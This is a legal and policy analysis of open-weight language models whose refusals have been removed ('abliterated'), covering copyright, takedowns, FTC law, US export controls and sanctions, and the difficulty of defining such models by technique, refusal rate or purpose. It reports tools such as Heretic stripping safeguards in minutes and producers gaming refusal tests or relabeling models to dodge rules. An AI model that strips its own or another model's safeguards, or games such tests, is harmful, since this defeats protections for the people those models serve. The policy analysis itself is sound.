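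European law has a separate right that protects investment in databases, but it covers the cost of collecting existing data, not of creating new data as training does. Only makers based in the EU can hold this right, so Mistral might at least try to claim it, but Meta's American parent company could not.

If copyright does protect weights, developers could enforce their licences much more effectively. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that someone who ignores the conditions of an open-source licence may infringe copyright as well as break a contract. Meta could then argue that every abliterated Llama 3.3 is an unauthorised adaptation.

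### Takedown notices

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, copyright owners can also act without going to court by sending a hub a notice that identifies an infringing file. The hub is protected from a copyright claim if it removes the file promptly. If the uploader disputes the removal with a counter-notice, the hub normally restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. This procedure would suit Meta well because a hub cannot use Section 230 against a copyright claim.

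In March 2023, Meta used a takedown notice to have GitHub remove a project that helped people download the first LLaMA model, whose weights had leaked. The complaint was about the leak, not about safeguards. There is no well-known example of a developer using a takedown notice against a model because someone had removed its refusals.

In May 2026, the Financial Times used Heretic to remove the refusals from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, although the model's licence bans this. Meta had a clear opportunity to enforce the licence, but Akerman's summary of the responses does not mention enforcement by anyone. Meta declined to comment but pointed to its policy on which models it considers safe to release. Google called abliteration a known problem for all open models, and GitHub defended hosting code that people might misuse.

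Developers have reasons not to send takedown notices. Weidmann says that people have used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total, so a developer would have to send notices in bulk and repeat them as copies reappeared. A sender that knowingly misrepresents its rights can also be liable for damages. The greatest risk is that a producer might contest the claim and win a ruling that weights have no copyright, which would hurt Meta far more than a few abliterated Llamas do.

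### American consumer-protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair business practices without waiting for a victim to sue. Deception is the simpler case. If Abliteration secretly kept its customers' prompts, or never investigated abuse despite saying it does, the FTC could pursue it for breaking a promise, regardless of how useful or dangerous its model was.

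A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The injured people need not be the company's customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), Neovi's website let users create and send cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts, and fraudsters used it to take other people's money. The Ninth Circuit held the company responsible for its own part in the harm, although others had committed the fraud. A vendor that knew its customers were writing ransomware and did nothing would be in a somewhat similar position. But Neovi delivered the bad cheques itself, while a vendor of a language model only supplies code that a criminal must still use.

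The FTC has also acted against sellers of spying tools. In 2008 it persuaded a court to halt sales of RemoteSpy, a keylogger whose maker taught buyers to disguise it as a harmless email attachment. A vendor of de-aligned models that taught customers to deploy malware would risk similar action.

The FTC's recent approach to AI favours vendors. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving people the means to produce fake customer reviews, and issued an order barring it from offering a review-writing tool. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency cancelled the order. It concluded that its complaint had not shown a violation, and its consumer protection director objected to condemning a technology merely because someone could misuse it. By that reasoning, selling an abliterated model with real uses in security research would not be unfair by itself.

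State and local authorities have been more active, but against image tools. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites under California's unfair competition law, which lets public lawyers sue over business practices that break other laws. By summer 2025, ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California. The city attorney could rely on existing laws against sexual deepfakes and child abuse images, but no such law forbids selling a text model without refusals. No American consumer agency appears to have acted against a company for selling one.

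## The American export control on model weights

American export law applies to hobbyists as well as vendors, because it depends on what leaves the country and who receives it, not on whether anyone makes money. In January 2025 the US government created an export control specifically for model weights, but it never enforced the control and formally repealed it in November 2026. The control would not have covered open-weight models whose safety training had been removed, because it excluded any model the public could download. Older rules still forbid Americans from dealing with certain people or helping certain weapons programmes.

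### How an upload becomes an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what people may send abroad from the United States. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export. A producer in Ohio who uploads weights to an American hub can therefore be an exporter even without sending them to a specific recipient.

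Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, access to a model's weights probably counts as a release of technology.

BIS has historically taken the position that letting foreign users run software remotely is not an export if they can't download it. A vendor like Abliteration that runs a model for customers abroad therefore faces less risk from export controls than a producer who shares the model file, although foreign users get much the same answers either way.

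Most uploads to a hub need no licence, because the regulations do not apply to "published" technology and software. Broadly, a file is published if anyone can get it and is free to pass it on, so posting it on a public website is normally enough. The exclusion does not depend on what the file does or who downloads it.

A producer who approves each applicant for access to a model has a weaker claim to the exclusion than one who releases it to everyone, so the more careful producer could face more regulation. BIS can also narrow the exclusion, as it did in 2020 by keeping control of ready-to-use files for 3D-printing guns that are posted online. It could try the same with weights, but would face the free-speech objections that Bernstein raised about encryption code.

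### What classification 4E091 covered

In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an export classification number, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. That is ten times the amount at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. Exporters needed a licence to send these weights to any country. BIS would normally refuse one unless the destination was among 18 close partners, such as Japan and Germany. It waived the requirement for many companies from those countries if they met security conditions.

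BIS used computing power as a rough measure of what a model can do. It feared that a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights even once might keep the model's full abilities permanently. It also observed that having the weights makes safeguards easier to remove. However, whether a model had safeguards did not affect whether it needed a licence.

The rule excluded published weights because BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and believed that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. BIS also judged that, for now, the benefits of open models outweighed the risks. The beneficiaries it named included small groups researching AI safety and companies making translation apps.

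BIS also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a model worse than one they could download. Each stronger open-weight release would therefore have exempted additional closed models.

People who adapted a published model had a generous allowance. Their version stayed outside 4E091, even if they kept it private, as long as the extra training took no more than the higher of two amounts:

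- 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP;
- 25% of the FLOP needed to train a model as capable as the best published one.

The percentage would have mattered only if training such a model took more than 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Abliterating the 27-billion-parameter model in the earlier European example took about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, roughly four billion times less than the fixed allowance. The model itself was also about 40 times below the main threshold.

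BIS also claimed authority over the weights of closed models above the threshold that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology. Further training did not end that authority, and BIS counted quantization, the compression that redistributors perform, as further training. But Z.ai publishes its weights, so this part of the rule would not have covered them either. For de-aligned models, 4E091 would have mattered mainly if somebody had obtained the secret weights of a frontier model, removed its refusals and sent the result abroad.

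### How the government dropped the rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. The law firm Thompson Hine (2025) reported that BIS had told its officials not to enforce the rule and had promised a formal notice and a replacement. The announcement did not legally repeal the rule, so 4E091 remained in the regulations for another 18 months.

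The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the control in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule removes 4E091 but keeps some of the old rule's provisions on chips. The new rule does not replace 4E091 with another control on weights, though BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still amend it.

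BIS can also restrict a product without listing it, by telling a particular company that it needs a licence. It did this to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, in a letter covering the closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

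The letter may not have been lawful, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, because a person who sends a prompt and reads the reply never receives the model itself. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later withdrew the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

That objection would not help a developer that planned to release weights, since downloaders do receive the model. BIS might therefore try sending such a letter to an American developer before a release. After the release, the weights would be published and outside the regulations. The method is also impractical against a large number of mostly anonymous producers.

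### Posting a model publicly and sending it privately

An American producer who removes the refusals from GLM-5.3-Flash and posts the resulting model for anyone to download needs no export licence, because the model is published. This is true even if people in Iran download it or the producer advertises ransomware in the model card.

Sanctions are a separate body of law. The Treasury Department forbids Americans to do business with the people and organisations on its lists, including by providing services. However, the main sanctions statute exempts "informational materials" that already exist. No court appears to have decided whether weights qualify, although a lawsuit over the Anthropic letter has raised a similar argument about Fable. The Treasury would also struggle to show that someone who posted a file publicly had dealt with a particular downloader.

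The producer has far less protection when helping a particular user. For example, someone at a foreign chemical weapons laboratory might download the public model and ask the producer for help adapting it. BIS forbids Americans to support such a programme without a licence, and support includes any service they know may assist it. The ban can apply even though the model is published. Knowing includes being aware that something is highly probable, so the producer could not safely ignore obvious signs of who was asking.

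Another statute makes it a crime to give "material support" to a designated terrorist organisation. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld that ban even as applied to people who wanted to teach such groups to resolve disputes peacefully. But the Court said the statute does not cover people who speak independently of the group. By analogy, posting a model for everyone carries much less legal risk than advising one of these groups on how to use it.

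If the producer emails the altered model to a foreign company instead of publishing it, the export regulations apply. The file probably belongs to a residual category called EAR99, which people can send to most countries without a licence. However, the Entity List names foreign organisations that Americans generally need a licence to supply, even with EAR99 items. The Commerce Department added Z.ai to the list in January 2025 under the name Zhipu, so the producer would need a licence to send Z.ai an altered copy of Z.ai's own model. Someone who wilfully broke this rule could face up to 20 years in prison.

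The producer could apparently avoid the requirement by posting the model publicly and telling the company where to find it, though everyone else could then get the model too. BIS might call that evasion, but the exclusion does not depend on the publisher's motive.

Sanctions are a greater risk to vendors than export controls. The vendor Abliteration does not routinely check who its customers are, and the Treasury can impose civil penalties on a company that did not know it was serving a sanctioned person. The Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud services. A hub runs a similar risk if it gives an account to someone on a sanctions list, whatever models that person uploads.

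### Chinese models and the November measures

None of these rules depend on whether a model refuses harmful requests. Sending a model privately to a listed company requires a licence even if the model still refuses such requests, and a public model needs no licence even if it was built to write malware. Export controls also do not help if the criminal who locked the clinic's records lives in the United States and downloaded the model from an American producer, because nothing has to leave the country.

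Many of the models that people abliterate also come from China. American export controls can restrict what an American producer does with GLM-5.3-Flash, but they did not stop Z.ai from publishing it. A 2019 executive order on foreign technology is better suited to models that come from abroad, since the Harvard Law Review essay describes it as aimed at imports. The Commerce Department used its powers under that order in 2024 to ban Kaspersky's antivirus software.

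The November 2026 rule addresses an earlier stage, the computing power that Chinese companies use to develop and run models. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

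If the rule works, Chinese labs may release fewer powerful models whose safety training others could remove. It does not affect models already online, and abliteration uses far too little computing power to reach the rule's threshold. The rule also does not require a hub to remove anything.

On 20 November, the Republican chairs of the House Select Committee on China (2026) and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published the *Joint Investigation Report* on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They found that these models are already widely used, partly because they are cheap and nearly as good as the best closed ones, and that much of this use is hard to track. According to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and recommended keeping the models out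 of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

The report has no legal force, and its main recommendations depend on where a model was made. They would apply to an unaltered GLM-5.3 but not to an abliterated version of Meta's Llama. Banks and government contractors might stop using Chinese models, while a hobbyist who removes the safety training from one and uploads the result would notice little change.

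Other ideas would affect hubs directly. In September 2026, Lawfare described talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations opposed broad restrictions on open models. If the Treasury sanctioned Z.ai, Hugging Face would probably have to close the company's account. It is much less clear whether it would also have to delete a stranger's abliterated copy, since Z.ai has little to do with that upload and the exemption for informational materials might apply. Congress has meanwhile considered a gentler bill, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

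### Whether to control open weights

The main reason to control open weights is that nobody can undo a release, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out. BIS's reasons for excluding open models have also weakened. It excluded them partly because they were less capable than closed ones, but the House chairs now describe Chinese open models as performing near the frontier.

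Critics reply that American controls would mostly restrict American developers. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down open-weight development in the United States probably would not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Another Just Security article argues that the controls would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access but do little to prevent misuse within the United States. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should keep open models available so that defensive tools can spread, and should pay more attention to the companies that provide access to models.

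Some writers take intermediate positions. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not courts decide that weights are speech.

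For de-aligned models, the critics have the better case. A producer can start from a Chinese model as easily as from an American one, and much of the harm may never cross a border. But BIS was right to ignore safeguards when deciding which weights to control, because somebody will soon remove them. The European Commission also ignores safeguards when deciding which models pose systemic risk. An export control therefore has to work before the base developer publishes the weights, when there is not yet a producer to hold responsible.

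## Can the law define an "abliterated" model?

The American export control covered powerful models whether or not they refused requests. A legislature that wanted to restrict only models without refusals would have to define them, and none of the laws in the earlier cases does so. It could draw six kinds of definition from those laws, but each would cover some harmless models or miss some dangerous ones.

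### Six definitions and six models

- By technique: somebody changed the weights in order to remove refusals. The American ban on guns with altered serial numbers works in a similar way, because it depends on what somebody did to the gun.
- By refusal rate: the model refuses fewer than a set share of harmful test requests, say 10%. Minnesota's nudification ban also depends on what a tool does when someone uses it.
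- By change from the base model: the model refuses much less often than the one it came from. The EU's one-third test also compares a model with its original, but it measures computing power, not behaviour.
- By designed purpose: somebody made or adapted the model for a particular crime, as in Britain's offence on child abuse image generators.
- By marketing: somebody advertises the model for a harmful use. Minnesota bans advertising a nudification service as well as running one.
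- By lack of precautions: somebody published the model without taking reasonable steps to prevent certain kinds of misuse. Australia makes hubs demand such steps from their uploaders.

A good definition would have to sort very different models sensibly. One test case is a raw base model, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1 from the French company Mistral, which has no refusals to remove because nobody has trained it to refuse anything. Another is R1 1776, and the rest are a general abliterated model, one that its producer labels for cyberattacks, an adapter that undresses people in images, and a compressed copy of any of these.

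In February 2025, Perplexity, an American AI search company, released the weights of R1 1776, a modified version of the Chinese lab DeepSeek's model R1. When asked about subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, R1 avoided the question or repeated the official position. To change this, Perplexity had experts list about 300 of these subjects and trained the model further on roughly 40,000 prompts. Perplexity deliberately removed trained refusals, as the producer of an abliterated model does, but few people outside China would want a law against what it did.

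The table shows which models each definition would cover.

| Definition | Raw base model | R1 1776 | General abliterated model | Model labelled for cyberattacks | Nudifying adapter | Compressed copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually no | Same as its original |
| Refusal rate under 10% | Depends on the scoring | Depends on the questions | Sometimes | Sometimes | Needs an image test | May differ from its original |
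| Change from the base model | No | Depends on the questions | Yes | Yes | Usually no | Depends on the comparison |
| Designed purpose | No | No | Usually no | Perhaps | Yes | Same as its original |
| Marketing | No | No | Usually no | Yes | Usually yes | Depends on the new label |
| Lack of precautions | Perhaps | Probably no | Probably yes | Probably yes | Yes | Depends on the copier |

A definition based on technique covers R1 1776 but usually misses the nudifying adapter, the more harmful of the two, because the adapter adds an ability, often to a pornographic image model that already had no refusals. Legislators could exclude R1 1776 by naming only abliteration, since Perplexity used further training, but that would also exclude every model whose producer removed its refusals by fine-tuning.

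A regulator may not be able to tell which technique a producer used. In the 10a Labs study *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the descriptions of 21% of the original uncensored models did not indicate the method, and those of another 17% mentioned abliteration but not the tool.

A definition that compares a model with its base has the advantage of not covering raw base models. But a compressed copy of an abliterated model refuses about as often as the file it was made from, so the copy has to be compared with the developer's original. 10a Labs could not identify the original for 777 of the repositories it kept, or 6.3%. Most of the 777 were compressed copies of models with invented names. If legislators measured a modification by the computing power it used, as the European Commission does, the definition would probably cover none of the six.

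### Measuring refusals

Whether a model meets a definition based on refusal rate depends heavily on the test, even though such a definition looks the most objective. In Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the average altered model still refused one unsafe prompt in five, so a rule that covered only models refusing fewer than 10% would exclude it. If the scores followed a bell curve, the rule would cover only about one in five altered models. An earlier version of the study, which 10a Labs cites, put average compliance at 74.1%, even further from the threshold.

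A threshold of 50% would have worked much better on this test. The most compliant of the five unaltered models, a DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights, complied with 39% of the prompts, and the others with 18% or less. But a different test would give different figures.

The choice of test prompts can greatly change the result. Altered versions of DeepSeek models complied with 50% of Sokhansanj's general prompts but 80% of those about conduct that EU law restricts. The unaltered models complied with almost none of the requests for harmful instructions, such as a phishing script, but with 30% of the requests for political misinformation aimed at the EU. Some prompts were unsafe only by Chinese standards, such as a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence, and a model like R1 1776 would score worse on safety for writing it.

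Someone must also decide what counts as a refusal. Sokhansanj counted partial answers as compliance, and errors and nonsense as non-compliance. Errors and nonsense made up 3.2% of the altered models' answers, so these models refused about 17% of the prompts, not 20%. This scoring could overstate refusals much more for a raw base model, which may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

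The result also depends on which AI model judges the answers. Sokhansanj tried four AI judges besides GPT-5 on the answers marked by hand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Sokhansanj about whether a model had complied in 97.3% of cases, but Llama 3.3 agreed in only 68.3%. A producer and a regulator could run the same model on the same questions and reach different verdicts because they used different judges.

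With only 50 prompts, chance also affects the result. A model that refuses 15% of all such requests would refuse fewer than five of a random 50 about one time in nine, which would put it under the 10% threshold. A longer test would reduce this problem but would not help with compression, which can change the refusal rate itself. A 15% threshold would cover the original abliterated GLM-5.3-Flash described in the first section but miss the compressed copy.

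Producers could also adjust their models to avoid the rule. A 10% rule would cover Audnai's remaining GLM-5.3, going by the refusal rate that Stokel-Walker quotes, but Audnai could probably escape it by restoring the refusal of racist jokes and leaving everything about hacking unlocked. A government could prevent this by keeping the questions secret, but people could not then check whether publishing a model was a crime. Such secrecy would be hard to defend in a criminal law, though it might be acceptable for a regulator that only orders removals.

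### Counting and classifying models

Even researchers who can choose their own definition have trouble finding the models it covers. 10a Labs found 17,727 candidates on Hugging Face, of which GPT-5 kept 12,360 and rejected 5,367. If GPT-5 sorted them correctly, a hub that deleted everything such a search returned would be wrong about three times in ten.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, called "guilt by association", meant to identify uncensored models without depending on names. The researchers started with 1,218 models they already knew to be uncensored and 171 datasets they had labelled. They drew a graph linking 17,104 models to the models and data they came from, and a program spread the labels along the links. If somebody had fine-tuned an uncensored model on a dataset of harmful answers, for example, the program would probably label the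 result uncensored too. It applied that label to 11,598 models, or 68% of the total.

The team tested 84 of these and found that all were uncensored. This is a good result for research, but it is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3.5%, or roughly 400 mislabeled models. It also gives little indication of how many uncensored models the program missed. A model's ancestry is a reason to investigate it, but a court would want evidence about the particular file before punishing its uploader.

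The larger difference is that 10a Labs looked for models whose safeguards somebody had intentionally removed, while Lin and colleagues included any model without proper filters and ethical safeguards. One of the most popular "uncensored" models in their study is therefore Mistral-7B-v0.1, which has more than 19 million downloads but never had safeguards removed. A statute with a definition like theirs would make Mistral a supplier of dangerous models for publishing an ordinary research product.

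Testing every model directly would avoid guesswork about names and ancestry. Lin and colleagues rejected this as impractical because Hugging Face had about 700,000 language models by June 2024 and each takes at least ten minutes to install. Installing them all on one machine would have taken more than 13 years. A hub could spread the work over many machines or test only popular models, so the main obstacle is cost, but it would still need an agreed test.

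### Labels and renaming

Definitions based on a model's purpose or marketing avoid the measurement problem, because a court can look at what the producer did and wrote. They also treat R1 1776 and raw base models sensibly. Their weakness is that a general abliterated model and one labelled for cyberattacks may behave almost identically, and the producer can switch between the two labels by editing the model's page.

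Audnai kept an abliterated GLM-5.3 online under a name without the words "for offensive cyber". The vendor Abliteration, by contrast, named its GLM-5.3 derivative abliterated-model-large-v2 and, as Gizmodo reports, promises AI that "doesn't say no". A regulator enforcing a rule against such words could find this company quickly, but the company could comply just as quickly by changing its wording and leaving the model as it is.

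A hub that automatically searched for exact copies under new names would not stop re-uploads for long, because changing a single weight makes a different file.

A model renamed to something bland would probably reach fewer users, because people find these models by searching for words like "abliterated". At least one large redistributor chose what to copy in the same way. A marketing rule could therefore reduce casual use but do little to stop people who already know which account to visit.

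A definition based on purpose is harder to evade, because prosecutors can use evidence beyond the label, such as private messages, earlier versions of the page and training data. This works well for a nudifying adapter, because its training pictures show what it is for, and anyone with a suitable base model can load it and see what it produces. Abliteration leaves much less evidence of purpose. The producer needs only some prompts that the model refuses and some that it answers, and would use much the same prompts whether the customer was a security tester or a thief.

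### What a broad definition would cost

Defining the class broadly, by technique or by low refusal rates, is the surest way to cover every dangerous model, but it would also cover some harmless ones. A rule that removed these models from hubs would hinder security testers as well as criminals.

A law that banned publishing such models, but not making or possessing them, would limit this damage, because a competent tester can abliterate a model privately in minutes. A competent criminal can too, so the law would mainly affect people who lack the skill or the computer to do it, including amateur attackers, students and small security firms.

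Researchers need to publish altered models so that others can download the same weights and more easily check findings such as Arditi's. Raw base models matter even more, because anyone studying how safety training works needs a model that has not had any. A research exemption, like Britain's defence for people who investigate crime, would help universities more than anonymous hobbyists, who might have to reveal their names to claim it.

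The harm to lawful speech is the hardest to justify. R1 1776 answers questions about events that a government wants people to forget. A ban on removing refusals on any subject would protect that government's censorship in countries that do not share it. One of Sokhansanj's "unsafe" prompts is a request for ways to organise an unauthorised strike in Shenzhen. Sokhansanj also notes that governments increasingly disagree about which answers are unsafe, and suggests letting communities or individuals adjust a model to their own values so that fewer people feel they need a fully uncensored one.

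Legislators could avoid the R1 1776 problem by listing the refusals that matter, such as those about malware, biological weapons and child abuse. This is probably the best version of a behavioural definition, but it would still need a test for each subject on the list. It would also cover a raw base model unless the law required a comparison with the original model. In the United States, it would invite the objection that the law restricts speech by subject.

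Given these costs, the purpose definition is the best choice for nudifying adapters and other abuse-tuned models, and legislators have mostly used it for those. It does not cover the ordinary abliterated model, and no simple change would cover that model without also covering a great deal of legitimate work. A duty to take reasonable precautions is more flexible because it does not require anyone to decide whether a model is "abliterated". This duty is much better suited to vendors, who keep control of their models, than to hobbyists, who lose control when they upload the file.

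### Bills that mention removing safeguards

California came closest to defining the removal of safeguards. Its *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defined a "post-training modification" to include "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse or misbehavior". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting partly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models.

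SB 1047 would have required the base developer to plan for such modifications, but would not have banned them. Before training a model, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol explaining how its tests would assess the risk of later changes. It could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a "covered model derivative" would cause or materially enable critical harm. Derivatives included unmodified copies, so the term also covered redistributors' files. The developer of an open-weight model would therefore have had to consider, before release, what people could do with it once its refusals were removed.

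The bill would usually have placed no duties on the person who removed the refusals, because it defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model, or who fine-tuned one using at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. A covered model was one that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The repealed export control used about the same computing threshold.

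The definition of a derivative also had a gap. It covered copies modified in ways "unrelated to fine-tuning", which probably included abliteration, since that edits the weights directly instead of training them on new data. But it covered fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $200 to remove its refusals was not a derivative, even though it would answer the same questions as an abliterated one. A court might have treated this as a drafting mistake.

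The bill would not have helped the clinic in the ransomware example either way, because it counted a cyberattack as critical harm only if the attack hit critical infrastructure and caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed in 2025, does not define the removal of safeguards.

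Federal bills use more general words. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would define a developer to include anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced AI system for use in commerce, and would count releasing an open-source system as deploying it. Someone who removed the refusals from a very powerful model might therefore become its developer. That would depend largely on whether "substantially" refers to the size of the change or to its effect, which is also unclear in the EU's rules.

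A House discussion draft from June 2026 goes further towards settling such questions by defining both "material modification" and "substantial modification", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. But its main safety duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so most producers would be exempt however those terms were defined. The draft would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, while allowing state laws on how people use or deploy them, so a state that banned abliteration would have to argue that removing refusals was not development.

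*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer federal proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. A regulator with these powers could account for abliteration without defining an abliterated model, by testing open-weight models with their refusals removed. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and the evaluations would not affect weights that people have already downloaded.
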